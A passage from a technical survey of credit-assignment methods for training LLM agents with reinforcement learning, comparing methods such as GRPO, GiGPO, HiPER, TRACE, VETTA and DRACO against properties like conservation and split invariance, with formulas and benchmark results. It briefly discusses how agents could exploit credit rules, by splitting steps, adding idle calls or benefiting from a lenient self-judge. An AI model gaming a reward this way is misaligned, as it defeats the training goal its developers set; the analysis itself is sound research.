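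The search for the first error handles repairs less well because it uses binary search, which assumes that a run stays off track once it has gone wrong. If the agents make an error at message 2, repair it at message 3 and make a fatal error at message 8, the search can return message 8 instead of message 2. The paper reports no experiments, so the effect of its signals on training is unknown.

### Gradients of a learned predictor

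*SPRM* begins with the prefix-difference lemma and then abandons prefix differences as too sensitive to noise. If the true change in value is 0.02 and the predictor's error changes by −0.03 between the two prefixes, the step gets the wrong sign. SPRM trains a small network $f$ to predict success from numerical representations of the question and all the steps together. It then integrates the network's gradient:

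$$\delta_t = (x_t - b) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t} f\bigl(B + a(X - B)\bigr)\, da$$

Here $x_t$ represents step $t$, $b$ is an empty baseline, and $X$ and $B$ are the full sets of step and baseline representations. As $a$ goes from 0 to 1, all the steps move from the baseline to their actual representations at the same rate, and each step gets credit for the part of the rise in predicted success that comes from its own change.

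For an ideal predictor this gives the Shapley value. In "all needed", let predicted success be the product of the three steps' fade-in levels, which is $a^3$ when every level is $a$. The gradient for each step is then $a^2$, which integrates to 1/3. In "either suffices", the search gets the integral of $a - a^2$, which is 1/6, and the edit gets the integral of $2a - a^2$, which is 2/3. SPRM starts from the objection that reasoning steps are not exchangeable, but this integral again treats them as joining in no particular order, so order affects the credits only if the predictor has learned to use it.

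The integrated credits add up to the difference between the predictions for the full solution and the empty baseline. Training then keeps only the sign of each credit, so credits of 1/6 and 2/3 become the same label and conservation no longer applies. SPRM also drops labels whose sign disagrees with a second estimate, which is based on removing steps from the predictor's input. SPRM trains a second output on the success rate of solutions that contain similar steps. That signal can reward an idle step that is merely common in good solutions, just as an average over logged runs can reward careful agents' idle searches.

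The main test was ProcessBench, in which a model must find the first error in a maths solution or recognize that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with errors and solutions without.

| Training labels | F1 |
|---|---|
| Prefix differences | 35.5 |
| Integrated credit, with the question left out as a player | 36.1 |
| Integrated credit | 50.2 |
| Integrated credit, filtered by the second estimate | 55.4 |
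| Full method, with similar steps | 60.0 |

A model of the same size trained by broadcasting the outcome to every step also scored 35.5, so prefix differences brought no benefit here. Integrated credit comes from a predictor of whole solutions and prefix differences from a predictor of partial ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the credit rule. Leaving out the question removes almost the entire gain while keeping the integration, which suggests that the first step otherwise absorbs errors in the predictor's starting value. The result is good evidence against taking the sign of noisy prefix differences, but it provides little evidence about prefix differences measured accurately by rerunning an agent.

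SPRM also helped choose among 32 programs per problem on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. It reached 52.1% accuracy, compared with 48.6% for broadcasting, a gain of about five problems out of 134. The steps were functions within a single program, and neither the maths nor the coding tests involved an agent that used tools.

### What the ablations isolate

None of these experiments changes one axiom while holding everything else fixed. The closest is SCAR's comparison with an equal split over tokens. Of the four Shapley axioms, an equal split satisfies conservation, symmetry and additivity but not the null-step property. SCAR scored higher on all three tasks, and on helpful answers the equal split did worse than no split. This is some evidence that giving no credit to text that contributes nothing helps training. But SCAR also groups the text into a tree, gives each span its reward at the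 span's last token, and queries the reward model many more times, and any of these could explain part of the gain.

The other ablations vary the number and shape of the sets (OSPO), which agents get marginal credit (SHARP), or both the predictor and the rule (SPRM). None compares the Owen value with the Shapley value on the same runs, so the experiments don't show whether symmetry across subgoals or level agreement improves training.

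There is even less evidence from nested agent runs. Of the five methods, only SHARP was tested on agents that delegate work and call tools. Its five benchmarks were the four in its average and a test of numerical reasoning over documents. SHARP divides credit no further than the helper, so all of a helper's tool calls share one advantage. None of the five methods, therefore, divided credit at two levels on an agent task.

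A direct test would not need many more agent runs than SHARP already uses. With three helpers, a researcher could measure the worth of all eight sets of helpers once per run, compute the Shapley, Owen, deletion and equal-split credits from those eight numbers, and train one model on each. Any difference between the models would come from the rule for dividing credit, because the worths would be measured the same way for all of them.

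## Critics, judges and group comparisons tested against the properties

To train most agents, developers compare whole runs, train a critic to predict success, or have a language model judge the steps. These methods don't use a game value, but they still give every step a number, so we can test them against the same properties.

### One advantage for the whole run

If we count each tool call as one step, GRPO seems to break almost every property. In the group where two of eight attempts pass, each call in a successful bug fix gets a credit of 1.73. The three calls total 5.2, and splitting the edit into two calls raises the total to 6.9.

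Most of this comes from counting credit per call, whereas training updates tokens. A better measure is a step's push, which is its advantage multiplied by its number of tokens. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses push to compare steps. If the search and the read take 20 tokens each and the edit takes 60, their pushes are about 35, 35 and 104. Splitting the edit into two edits of 30 tokens each would leave their combined push at about 104, so GRPO satisfies level agreement and split invariance by this measure.

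The null-step property fails under either measure. If the agent also spends 40 tokens restating the bug report, the restatement gets a push of 69, twice what the search gets. These pushes roughly cancel over many runs, so they add noise to training but don't steer it toward a wrong goal. GRPO adds no step rewards, so it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

Agents can still improve a lot when trained on this coarse signal. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on search tasks. GRPO training raised its accuracy from 7.2% to 30.0% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents.

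### Comparing runs that reach the same state

GiGPO, a 2025 method by Feng and colleagues, adds a local comparison to the trajectory's advantage $A_i$. It groups turns from different attempts that start from the same observation, and compares what happened afterwards:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = A_i + \omega\,\frac{G_{i,t} - \text{mean}(G)}{\text{std}(G)}$$

Here $G_{i,t}$ is the reward that attempt $i$ earned from turn $t$ onwards, the mean and standard deviation are over the matching turns, and $\omega$ sets the weight of the comparison.

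Suppose four attempts see the same search results. Two read the file and succeed. The other two edit without reading, and one of them succeeds. The local term is 0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the failure, so reading averages 0.58 and editing without reading averages −0.58. This comparison comes close to the restored-state experiment that Zhang recommends, without any reruns. But two attempts can see the same text while their repositories differ, and then the comparison mixes the effect of the action with that of the hidden difference.

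The local terms cancel across the matching turns but not within a run, so conservation fails. An idle turn in a successful run still gets $A_i$, so the null-step property fails too. Splitting a turn creates a halfway state, and if no other attempt visited that state, the second half has nothing to be compared with and gets only the trajectory's advantage.

GiGPO's results vary with how often states recur. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes GiGPO's published success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model as 90.2% on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld and 75.2% in the simulated shop WebShop. GRPO scored 77.6% and 66.1%. In Tao and colleagues' search experiments, however, GiGPO did worse than GRPO at both model sizes, with 27.7% against 30.0% for the smaller model and 33.0% against 36.4% for the larger. Search agents word their queries differently and probably reach the same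 state less often.

### Learned values for steps, turns and subgoals

AgentPRM, which Xi and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores each step for promise and progress. Promise is how likely the agent is to reach the goal from there, and progress is how much the step changed that likelihood. In the bug fix with values of 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 1, the promise scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 1, which total 2.8. The progress scores are 0.3, 0 and 0.1, which total 0.4. An idle call after the read would raise the promise total to 3.7 and leave the progress total at 0.4. Promise is therefore dangerous as a reward to be summed, though it is useful for choosing among unfinished runs. Progress is a prefix difference, and it has the properties of one if the model computes it by subtraction, but only approximately if the model predicts it separately.

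ArCHer (Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early method with critics at more than one level. It learns the values of whole utterances and uses those values to guide a policy that chooses tokens. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moves the upper level from turns to subgoals. At every turn, its agent writes whether it is keeping or switching its subgoal, what the subgoal is, and which action it will take.

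HiPER's critic has two outputs. $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ is the expected outcome when the agent is about to choose a subgoal in state $s$, and $V^{\text{low}}(s,o)$ is the expected outcome once it is pursuing subgoal $o$. For a subgoal that lasts from turn $b$ until the next one starts at turn $b'$, the temporal-difference errors without discounting are

$$\delta^{\text{high}} = \sum_{t=b}^{b'-1} r_t + V^{\text{high}}(s_{b'}) - V^{\text{high}}(s_b), \qquad \delta_t^{\text{low}} = r_t + V_t^{\text{next}} - V^{\text{low}}(s_t, o)$$

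where $V_t^{\text{next}}$ is $V^{\text{low}}$ at the next turn, except at the subgoal's last turn, where it is $V^{\text{high}}(s_{b'})$. Adding up the lower-level errors cancels everything in between and gives

$$\delta^{\text{high}} = \bigl[V^{\text{low}}(s_b, o) - V^{\text{high}}(s_b)\bigr] + \sum_{t=b}^{b'-1} \delta_t^{\text{low}}$$

The bracketed term is the credit for choosing the subgoal. Suppose the value is 0.6 at the start, 0.7 after the agent chooses "locate", 0.9 after the search and still 0.9 after the read. The subgoal's credit of 0.3 is then 0.1 for the choice, 0.2 for the search and 0 for the read. If we count the choice as a step, level agreement holds exactly, even when the critic's predictions are poor.

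To compute the advantages used in training, HiPER adds later errors to each error, with weights that shrink according to a parameter $\lambda$. These advantages therefore add up across levels only when $\lambda = 0$. Peng and colleagues prove that their estimate of the policy gradient is unbiased if $\lambda = 1$ and the critic is exact. They also prove, under similar assumptions, that the advantages for actions vary no more than those from a method without subgoals.

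With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER reached 97.4% on ALFWorld and 83.3% on WebShop, compared with the 90.8% and 75.2% reported in GiGPO's own paper. Part of the gain comes from the prompt that makes the agent state its subgoals. With a smaller model on ALFWorld, this prompt alone raised PPO from 68.2% to 81.3%. HiPER reached 95.3% with that model, so the two-level credit and its critic probably account for most of the remaining 14 points.

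### Turn credit from the likelihood of the right answer

TRACE replaces the trained critic with a frozen copy of the starting model. After each tool call, this copy scores the transcript as SWAP does, by the average log-probability per token of the correct answer. If the score after $k$ calls is $\bar{\ell}_k$, the remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar{\ell}_k + \epsilon$, with a small constant $\epsilon$. The credit for the next call is

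$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Halving the gap earns a credit of $\log 2$, about 0.69, whether the gap was large or small. The credits add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, so splitting a call or adding idle calls doesn't change the total if the gaps stay the same.

TRACE gives up this property in training because a search may help only after the agent opens one of its results. It therefore replaces each call's credit with a weighted average of the credits for that call and the next few. The reported runs averaged over three calls, with each later call weighted 0.8 times as much as the one before. Suppose the agent has to name the faulty function, and the gap falls from 4 to 2 after the search and from 2 to 0.5 after the read. The table shows what happens if an idle call comes between the two.

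| Credit rule | Search | Idle call | Read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no idle call | 0.69 | | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| One step, with idle call | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Window, no idle call | 1.00 | | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| Window, with idle call | 0.65 | 0.62 | 1.39 | 2.65 |

The idle call receives almost as much credit as the search, and the total rises. When the window reaches the end of the run, TRACE also adds a share of the outcome advantage, which rewards idle calls near the end of a successful run.

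The final advantage is the outcome advantage plus 0.2 times the turn credit. The outcome term ties training to correct answers but does not guarantee policy invariance. TRACE does not reset the last potential to zero, so a run earns extra credit if the right answer is easy to predict just before the agent answers, even if the agent then answers wrongly.

On BrowseComp-Plus, TRACE reached 35.6% with the 4-billion-parameter model and 42.6% with a 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 30.0% and 36.4% for GRPO. The telescoping sum may matter less than the scale of the credit. The plain change in log-probability, which also telescopes, scored 32.4%. Dividing each change by the remaining gap doesn't telescope but scored 34.6%, and the log-ratio scored 35.5%. These were single training runs, so the last two scores are hard to tell apart. Like SWAP, TRACE also needs the text of the correct answer.

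### Token corrections that average zero

VETTA trains one critic with separate outputs for turns and tokens. Simply adding the two advantages would count the quality of the turn twice, because the token advantages also reflect how well the run went. VETTA therefore subtracts their mean within the turn. For token $j$ of turn $k$,

$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\bigl(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}} - \overline{A_k^{\text{tok}}}\bigr)$$

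where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a turn has an advantage of 0.3 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, with a mean of 0.2. With $\alpha = 1$, the tokens get 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which average 0.3. Direct addition would give 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.5.

The corrections always sum to zero, so the turn keeps its mean credit whatever the critic predicts. In terms of push, this is exact level agreement between turns and tokens. The corrections can still be inaccurate for individual tokens. With the settings Chen and colleagues used, and a reward that arrives only at the end of a turn, a token's correction is proportional to the turn's average predicted value minus the predicted value just before that token. If the predicted values before four tokens are 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, the corrections are proportional to 0.15, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.15. The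 first token gets the same correction as the second, although only the second raised the predicted value.

Averaging over many continuations mostly fixes this. Better tokens still get higher average credit than worse ones in the same position if the critic is exact, turns have a fixed length, and there is no discounting. This is not guaranteed when the agent can change the length of a turn, because the mean then depends on how much the agent writes.

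Chen and colleagues tested the centring directly on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Success was 72.8% with centred corrections, 55.0% with direct addition, 67.4% with token credit alone and 59.8% with turn credit alone. The 17.8-point gap between centred corrections and direct addition is the best evidence in this group of methods that level agreement helps training, but each version was trained only once. Another run with turn credit alone, whose critic learned only turn values, reached 68.0%, so changing the critic moved the result by 8 points without any change to the credit rule. In a separate sweep of the correction's strength, success on WebShop fell from 73.8% at $\alpha = 3$ to 59.7% at $\alpha = 1$, although both settings preserved the turn's mean.

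With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA scored 95.5% on ALFWorld and 76.0% on WebShop. The best alternatives that Chen and colleagues compared it with scored 94.3% and 75.2%.

### DRACO: redistributing an advantage by rubric

DRACO is for tasks where no test can check the result. A language model judge writes pass-or-fail criteria for each task, first from the instructions and then from what the sampled attempts did. The method drops any criterion that all attempts satisfied. If attempt $i$ passes $p_i$ of the remaining criteria and fails $f_i$, its reward is $(p_i - f_i)/(p_i + f_i)$, which GRPO turns into an advantage $A_i$.

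The judge also cites the steps responsible for each verdict. The quality $Q_j$ of step $j$ is the share of passes among the verdicts that cite it, and a step with no citations gets the average quality of the cited ones. In a run with a positive advantage, the step's weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$, so good steps get most of the reinforcement. In a run with a negative advantage, the weight is $1 - Q_j$, so bad steps get most of the discouragement. Each token in step $j$ then gets

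$$a_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k} \cdot \frac{N}{n_j} \cdot A_i$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ the number in all steps together. Multiplying by $n_j$ gives the step's push, $A_i N w_j / \sum_k w_k$.

Gandhi and colleagues prove seven properties of this formula, which hold for any verdicts unless all the weights are zero. If all the weights are zero, DRACO falls back on GRPO.

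| Property | What it guarantees | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | The pushes add up to $A_i N$, as under GRPO | The total still grows with the number of tokens |
| No signal | Unanimous verdicts give all steps equal pushes | This differs from GRPO when steps differ in length |
| Sign preservation | No step's advantage has the opposite sign to the run's | A harmful step in a winning run never gets a penalty |
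| Monotone correctness | Better steps get more push in winning runs and less discouragement in losing ones | A long good step can have a smaller advantage per token than a short worse one |
| Length independence | A step's share of the push does not depend on its length | Padding still raises the total being shared |
| Reward-scale invariance | Scaling the advantage scales every push equally | A change of sign reverses the weights |
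| Winner-loser symmetry | Quality $Q$ in a losing run has the same weight as $1-Q$ in a winning run | A lenient judge makes more errors in one direction |

Sign preservation prevents the fault in OSPO that rewarded a harmful phrase in a bad response. Length independence is weaker than its name suggests. Padding a step can increase its total reinforcement because $N$ includes the padding, although Gandhi and colleagues say it cannot. In their example, two equally good steps of 2 and 4 tokens each get a total of 3. If the first step grows to 8 tokens, $N$ rises from 6 to 12 and each step gets 6.

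The null-step property fails because steps without citations are assigned the average quality. In one logged run, the last of seven steps had no citations but was reinforced more than any of the four steps with mixed verdicts. The run failed three of its five criteria and counted as a winner only because the rest of its group did worse.

### What happens when a DRACO step is split

Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a step changes every step's share. Suppose a winning run has $A_i = 1$ and consists of a 40-token read and a 60-token edit, both of quality 1. The agent could instead make the same edit in two 30-token calls, each also of quality 1.

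| | Push on the read | Push on the edit or edits | Advantage per token, read | Advantage per token, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edit | 50 | 50 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Two edits | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0.83 | 1.11 |

The total stays at 100, but the edits gain a third and the read loses a third. In a losing run where both steps had quality 0, the same split would shift blame from the read to the edits. The Shapley value has the same problem with splitting, because both rules treat each new piece as a whole step.

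Removing $n_j$ from the denominator and replacing $\sum_k w_k$ with $\sum_k n_k w_k$ would make the rule split invariant. The read would get 40 and the edit 60, both before and after the split. But longer steps would then get more credit for the same quality, which DRACO was designed to avoid. A rule whose shares depend only on quality cannot be split invariant, because each half of a good step counts as much as the whole step.

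Gandhi and colleagues reply that the environment fixes the step boundaries, because each code block the agent submits is one step. The developer therefore can't move the boundaries, but the agent still decides how many blocks to write.

### DRACO's results and its judge

Gandhi and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate nine simulated apps. The table gives this model's results as percentages. A scenario counts as solved only if the agent completes every task in it. The τ-bench tasks are from a simulated bank that was not part of training.

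| Test | Outcome reward | Dynamic rubrics without step credit | DRACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld normal, tasks | 80.0 | 82.1 | 85.3 |
| AppWorld normal, scenarios | 59.3 | 64.9 | 70.6 |
| AppWorld challenge, tasks | 59.9 | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| AppWorld challenge, scenarios | 38.3 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| τ-bench banking, one attempt | 17.6 | 19.7 | 20.4 |
| τ-bench banking, success in all three attempts | 9.3 | 9.3 | 8.6 |

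Step credit clearly did better on the normal test, but the differences elsewhere are small or mixed. A fixed rubric without step credit solved 42.4% of the challenge scenarios, more than DRACO. Each figure averages the last three checkpoints of a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

With the fixed rubric, step credit raised task completion on the normal test only from 81.1% to 81.9%. The agent soon passed nearly every criterion, and by the end of training the verdicts did not distinguish between steps in 92% of runs, compared with 57% under dynamic rubrics. Gandhi and colleagues say that such runs train exactly as they would under GRPO, but the formula still shifts training weight from long steps to short ones.

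The judge matters more than these proofs suggest. A step usually has only one citation, so a single verdict often sets its quality to 0 or 1. If the judge always passes a certain kind of search, training reinforces that search in winning runs and neither reinforces nor penalizes it in losing runs where another step failed. The search can therefore become more common even if it mostly appears in losing runs. This is useful if the judge is right about the search, but if it is wrong, more runs will not correct the mistake, whereas under GRPO they would.

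When the model replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge of its own runs, the cost of judging 100 training steps fell from $1,607 to $316, and success on the normal test fell to 81.1%. In a separate comparison, a simpler version of this self-judge marked as passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had marked as failed, and it grew more lenient during training. Gandhi and colleagues did not check either judge's citations against human labels or reruns.

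### Exact formulas and learned approximations

DRACO's conservation and VETTA's zero-mean corrections follow from arithmetic, so they would hold even if the judge or critic produced random numbers. A method can therefore conserve credit exactly while giving it to the wrong steps. The null-step property, by contrast, depends on whether the judge or critic recognizes an idle step. Zhang calls critics, process reward models and judges proxies unless someone calibrates them against continuations or interventions.

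Some methods only approximate conservation too. *HISR* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to divide a run into subgoals and trains a model to give each one a reward $r_i$. The loss is $(R - \sum_i r_i)^2$, so the rewards add up to the outcome $R$ only where the model fits perfectly. HISR then multiplies each reward by an importance score and rescales them all, after which they no longer add up to $R$. A subgoal's importance is the sum of its turns' scores, and a neutral turn scores 1, so a subgoal with four neutral turns gets four times as much as one with the same fitted reward and a single neutral turn. The agent also earns a bonus for every action the environment can execute, which could encourage it to take more actions.

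Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) deliberately give up conservation in *Self-Credit*. Their agent summarizes its history and cites the turns that mattered. In successful runs, the method multiplies a cited turn's advantage by a weight above 1, unless failed runs cite a similar turn. In failed runs, it can increase the penalty on turns that only failed runs cite. It does not rescale the other turns to compensate.

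The weights depend on the outcome, so they can reverse an update, as in the earlier example with the search and the read. A call that the agent cites only after successes can gain more than a slightly better call that it never cites. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Self-Credit still beat the strongest baseline on BrowseComp-Plus by 8.5 points, or about seven of the 83 test questions.

### The methods compared

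In the table, conservation means the credits add up to a fixed total for the whole run, such as the trajectory's push or the change in value from start to finish. The null-step column concerns a single run. Level agreement applies to the levels the method uses, and policy invariance applies to the credit as it enters training. "Depends" means the answer varies with the settings, the accuracy of a learned model or the way the credits are used.

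| Method | Conservation | Null step | Level agreement | Split invariance | Policy invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| GiGPO | fails | fails | holds | depends | not stated |
| AgentPRM | depends | depends | depends | depends | not stated |
| ArCHer | not stated | depends | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| HiPER | depends | depends | depends | depends | depends |
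| TRACE, one-step credit alone | holds | depends | holds | holds | fails |
| TRACE, as trained | fails | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| VETTA | fails | fails | holds | fails | not stated |
| DRACO | holds | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| HISR | fails | depends | not stated | fails | fails |
| Self-Credit | fails | fails | holds | depends | fails |
| SCAR | holds | depends | holds | depends | depends |
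| OSPO | holds | holds | not stated | fails | fails |
| SHARP | fails | fails | holds | fails | not stated |
| SPRM | fails | depends | not stated | fails | not stated |

GRPO has the most entries marked "holds" because it barely assigns credit, so the number of properties a method satisfies is a poor basis for choosing one.

### Which violations do harm

Besides VETTA's test of centring, the best evidence that violating the properties does harm comes from varying how far TRACE departs from its telescoping credit and from the outcome reward. With the longest look-ahead window that Tao and colleagues tried, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell to 28.9%, below GRPO's 30.0%. Raising the weight of the turn credit at first increased accuracy, up to 35.6%, but the largest weight lowered it to 31.1%. Moderate violations did no visible damage and may have helped, since a look-ahead window also passes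 credit back to searches that proved useful later.

Other violations have so far been harmless. HiPER lets the agent set its own subgoal boundaries, which it could in principle exploit, but Peng and colleagues found that the agent switched subgoals often early in training and less often later, without switching at every turn. DRACO's rule favors split steps, yet its agent took fewer turns on AppWorld's normal test, averaging 14.7 compared with 16.4 without step credit and 18.7 before training. Both experiments lasted at most 150 rounds of training, and an agent might learn to exploit these violations in a longer run.

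It is harder to establish how much violating the null-step property hurts training. TRACE and DRACO both beat methods that give every step the same advantage, but neither gives idle steps zero credit, so their gains come from better credit in general and not from this property. The idle-call test from the checklist would help show whether the violation only adds noise, in which case the average push on idle calls would be near zero, or teaches the agent to make idle calls, in which case it would be clearly positive.
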